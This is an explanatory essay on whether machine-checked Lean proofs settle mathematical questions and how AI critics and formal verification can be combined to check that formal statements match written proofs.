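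### Whether an unreadable proof is enough

Mathematicians disagree about the value of a proof that nobody can read. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture and led its formalization, values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability. A proof that software has checked down to the basic rules of logic provides both, however long it is.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, take the opposite view. They argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing, generalizing and using it. They now describe the October release as "industrial pollution" of mathematics because it uses up limited human attention. Their objections concern specification (whether the formalization is faithful), regress (what checks the checker) and utility.

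In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but he calls this an appeal to authority. He doesn't consider himself to know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

Mathematicians often rely on authority when they cite theorems they haven't checked. Lean is a better authority than most, because anyone can inspect its rules and run the check again. So Friedman's point gives little reason to doubt a verified theorem, but it explains why verification leaves many mathematicians dissatisfied.

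The disagreement is easier to resolve for a particular use of the proof. Many papers prove results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, including sharp bounds on how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from the usual estimate. A checked proof is enough for those results because they depend only on the hypothesis being true. But a mathematician who wants to prove a similar hypothesis for other functions needs the ideas behind the proof, which are hard to find in 17 million lines of code.

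Buzzard's view of the Fermat formalization fits this distinction. He told The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. This is understandable, since mathematicians had accepted the theorem for about 30 years. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the models followed a 1995 account of the original proof rather than the modern approach Buzzard had been formalizing.

Formalization can also help people understand a proof. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean. According to a talk published by Lean (2026), the team simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using Lean as a guide. Scholze called the software "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". But people did that formalization by hand, and they might learn much less from one that a model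 completes in a few days.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five other leading formalizers (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but are deeply concerned by calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They warn that doing it badly would waste resources and probably do lasting damage.

### Using a critic and Lean together

A critic can help check whether Lean code matches the written proof, which Lean can't check itself. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean code and asked whether Lemma 8.6 matched. In under three and a half minutes, the model reported that one version had four derivatives and the other had five. It quoted the relevant lines from both and explained where the extra derivative came from. The researchers already suspected this lemma and told the model so, which made the task easier than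 searching the whole paper.

A group led by Martin Vechev at ETH Zurich has built HumanLean, a tool that traces the theorems and assumptions a proof uses and looks for differences between the code and the text. Cole (2026) reports in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* that a test on nine papers found no errors. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers with errors could still be as high as about 34%.

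Anyone with access to a model can check a formal statement in a similar way:

1. Fix the statement before anyone writes the proof. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, recommends *challenge files*, which contain the theorem with its proof left blank. A tool such as Comparator can then confirm that a submitted proof establishes that theorem and not a slightly different one.
2. Ask a model that hasn't seen the paper to explain the formal statement and its new definitions in ordinary language, then compare the explanation with the original.
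3. Test small and extreme values. An explanation that simply turns `n - 5 = 0` into "*n* minus 5 equals 0" repeats the mistake, but listing the solutions from 0 to 5 exposes it.
4. Try to disprove the statement, and confirm that its assumptions can all hold at once. Contradictory assumptions make any conclusion provable.

The earlier results on comparing problems with their Lean translations suggest the model will catch most mismatches but also flag many correct translations. A person should therefore check what it flags, as with any other critique.

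Lean can also settle a dispute over a step that a critic flags. Suppose a critic flags one lemma in a 40-page proof and the author disagrees. They can agree on a formal statement of the lemma and ask a model to try both to prove and to disprove it. A proof answers the objection, and a disproof usually gives a counterexample that both can check by hand. If neither attempt succeeds, an expert needs to review the lemma. This avoids formalizing the rest of the proof, and a single lemma usually has far fewer definitions to read than a whole paper.

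A written explanation is still useful after a theorem has been formally proved. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for one of the main supporting theorems. They proved the theorem in another way and wrote a paper explaining the problem. The formal proof, which is 43.1 million lines of code, shows that the classification holds, but other mathematicians will need the paper to learn what was wrong with the old argument.

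### Choosing between them

Lean is the better choice when the decision depends only on whether a theorem is true, and someone competent can read the formal statement, its new definitions and the list of axioms. A critic is better when the decision depends on a particular written argument, as in grading, refereeing and repairing a proof, or when no faithful formal statement exists yet. If an important lemma is still in dispute after the critic's objection, that lemma is worth formalizing. If nobody can vouch for the formal statement, successful compilation doesn't settle whether the original theorem is true, and an expert still has to read the written proof.
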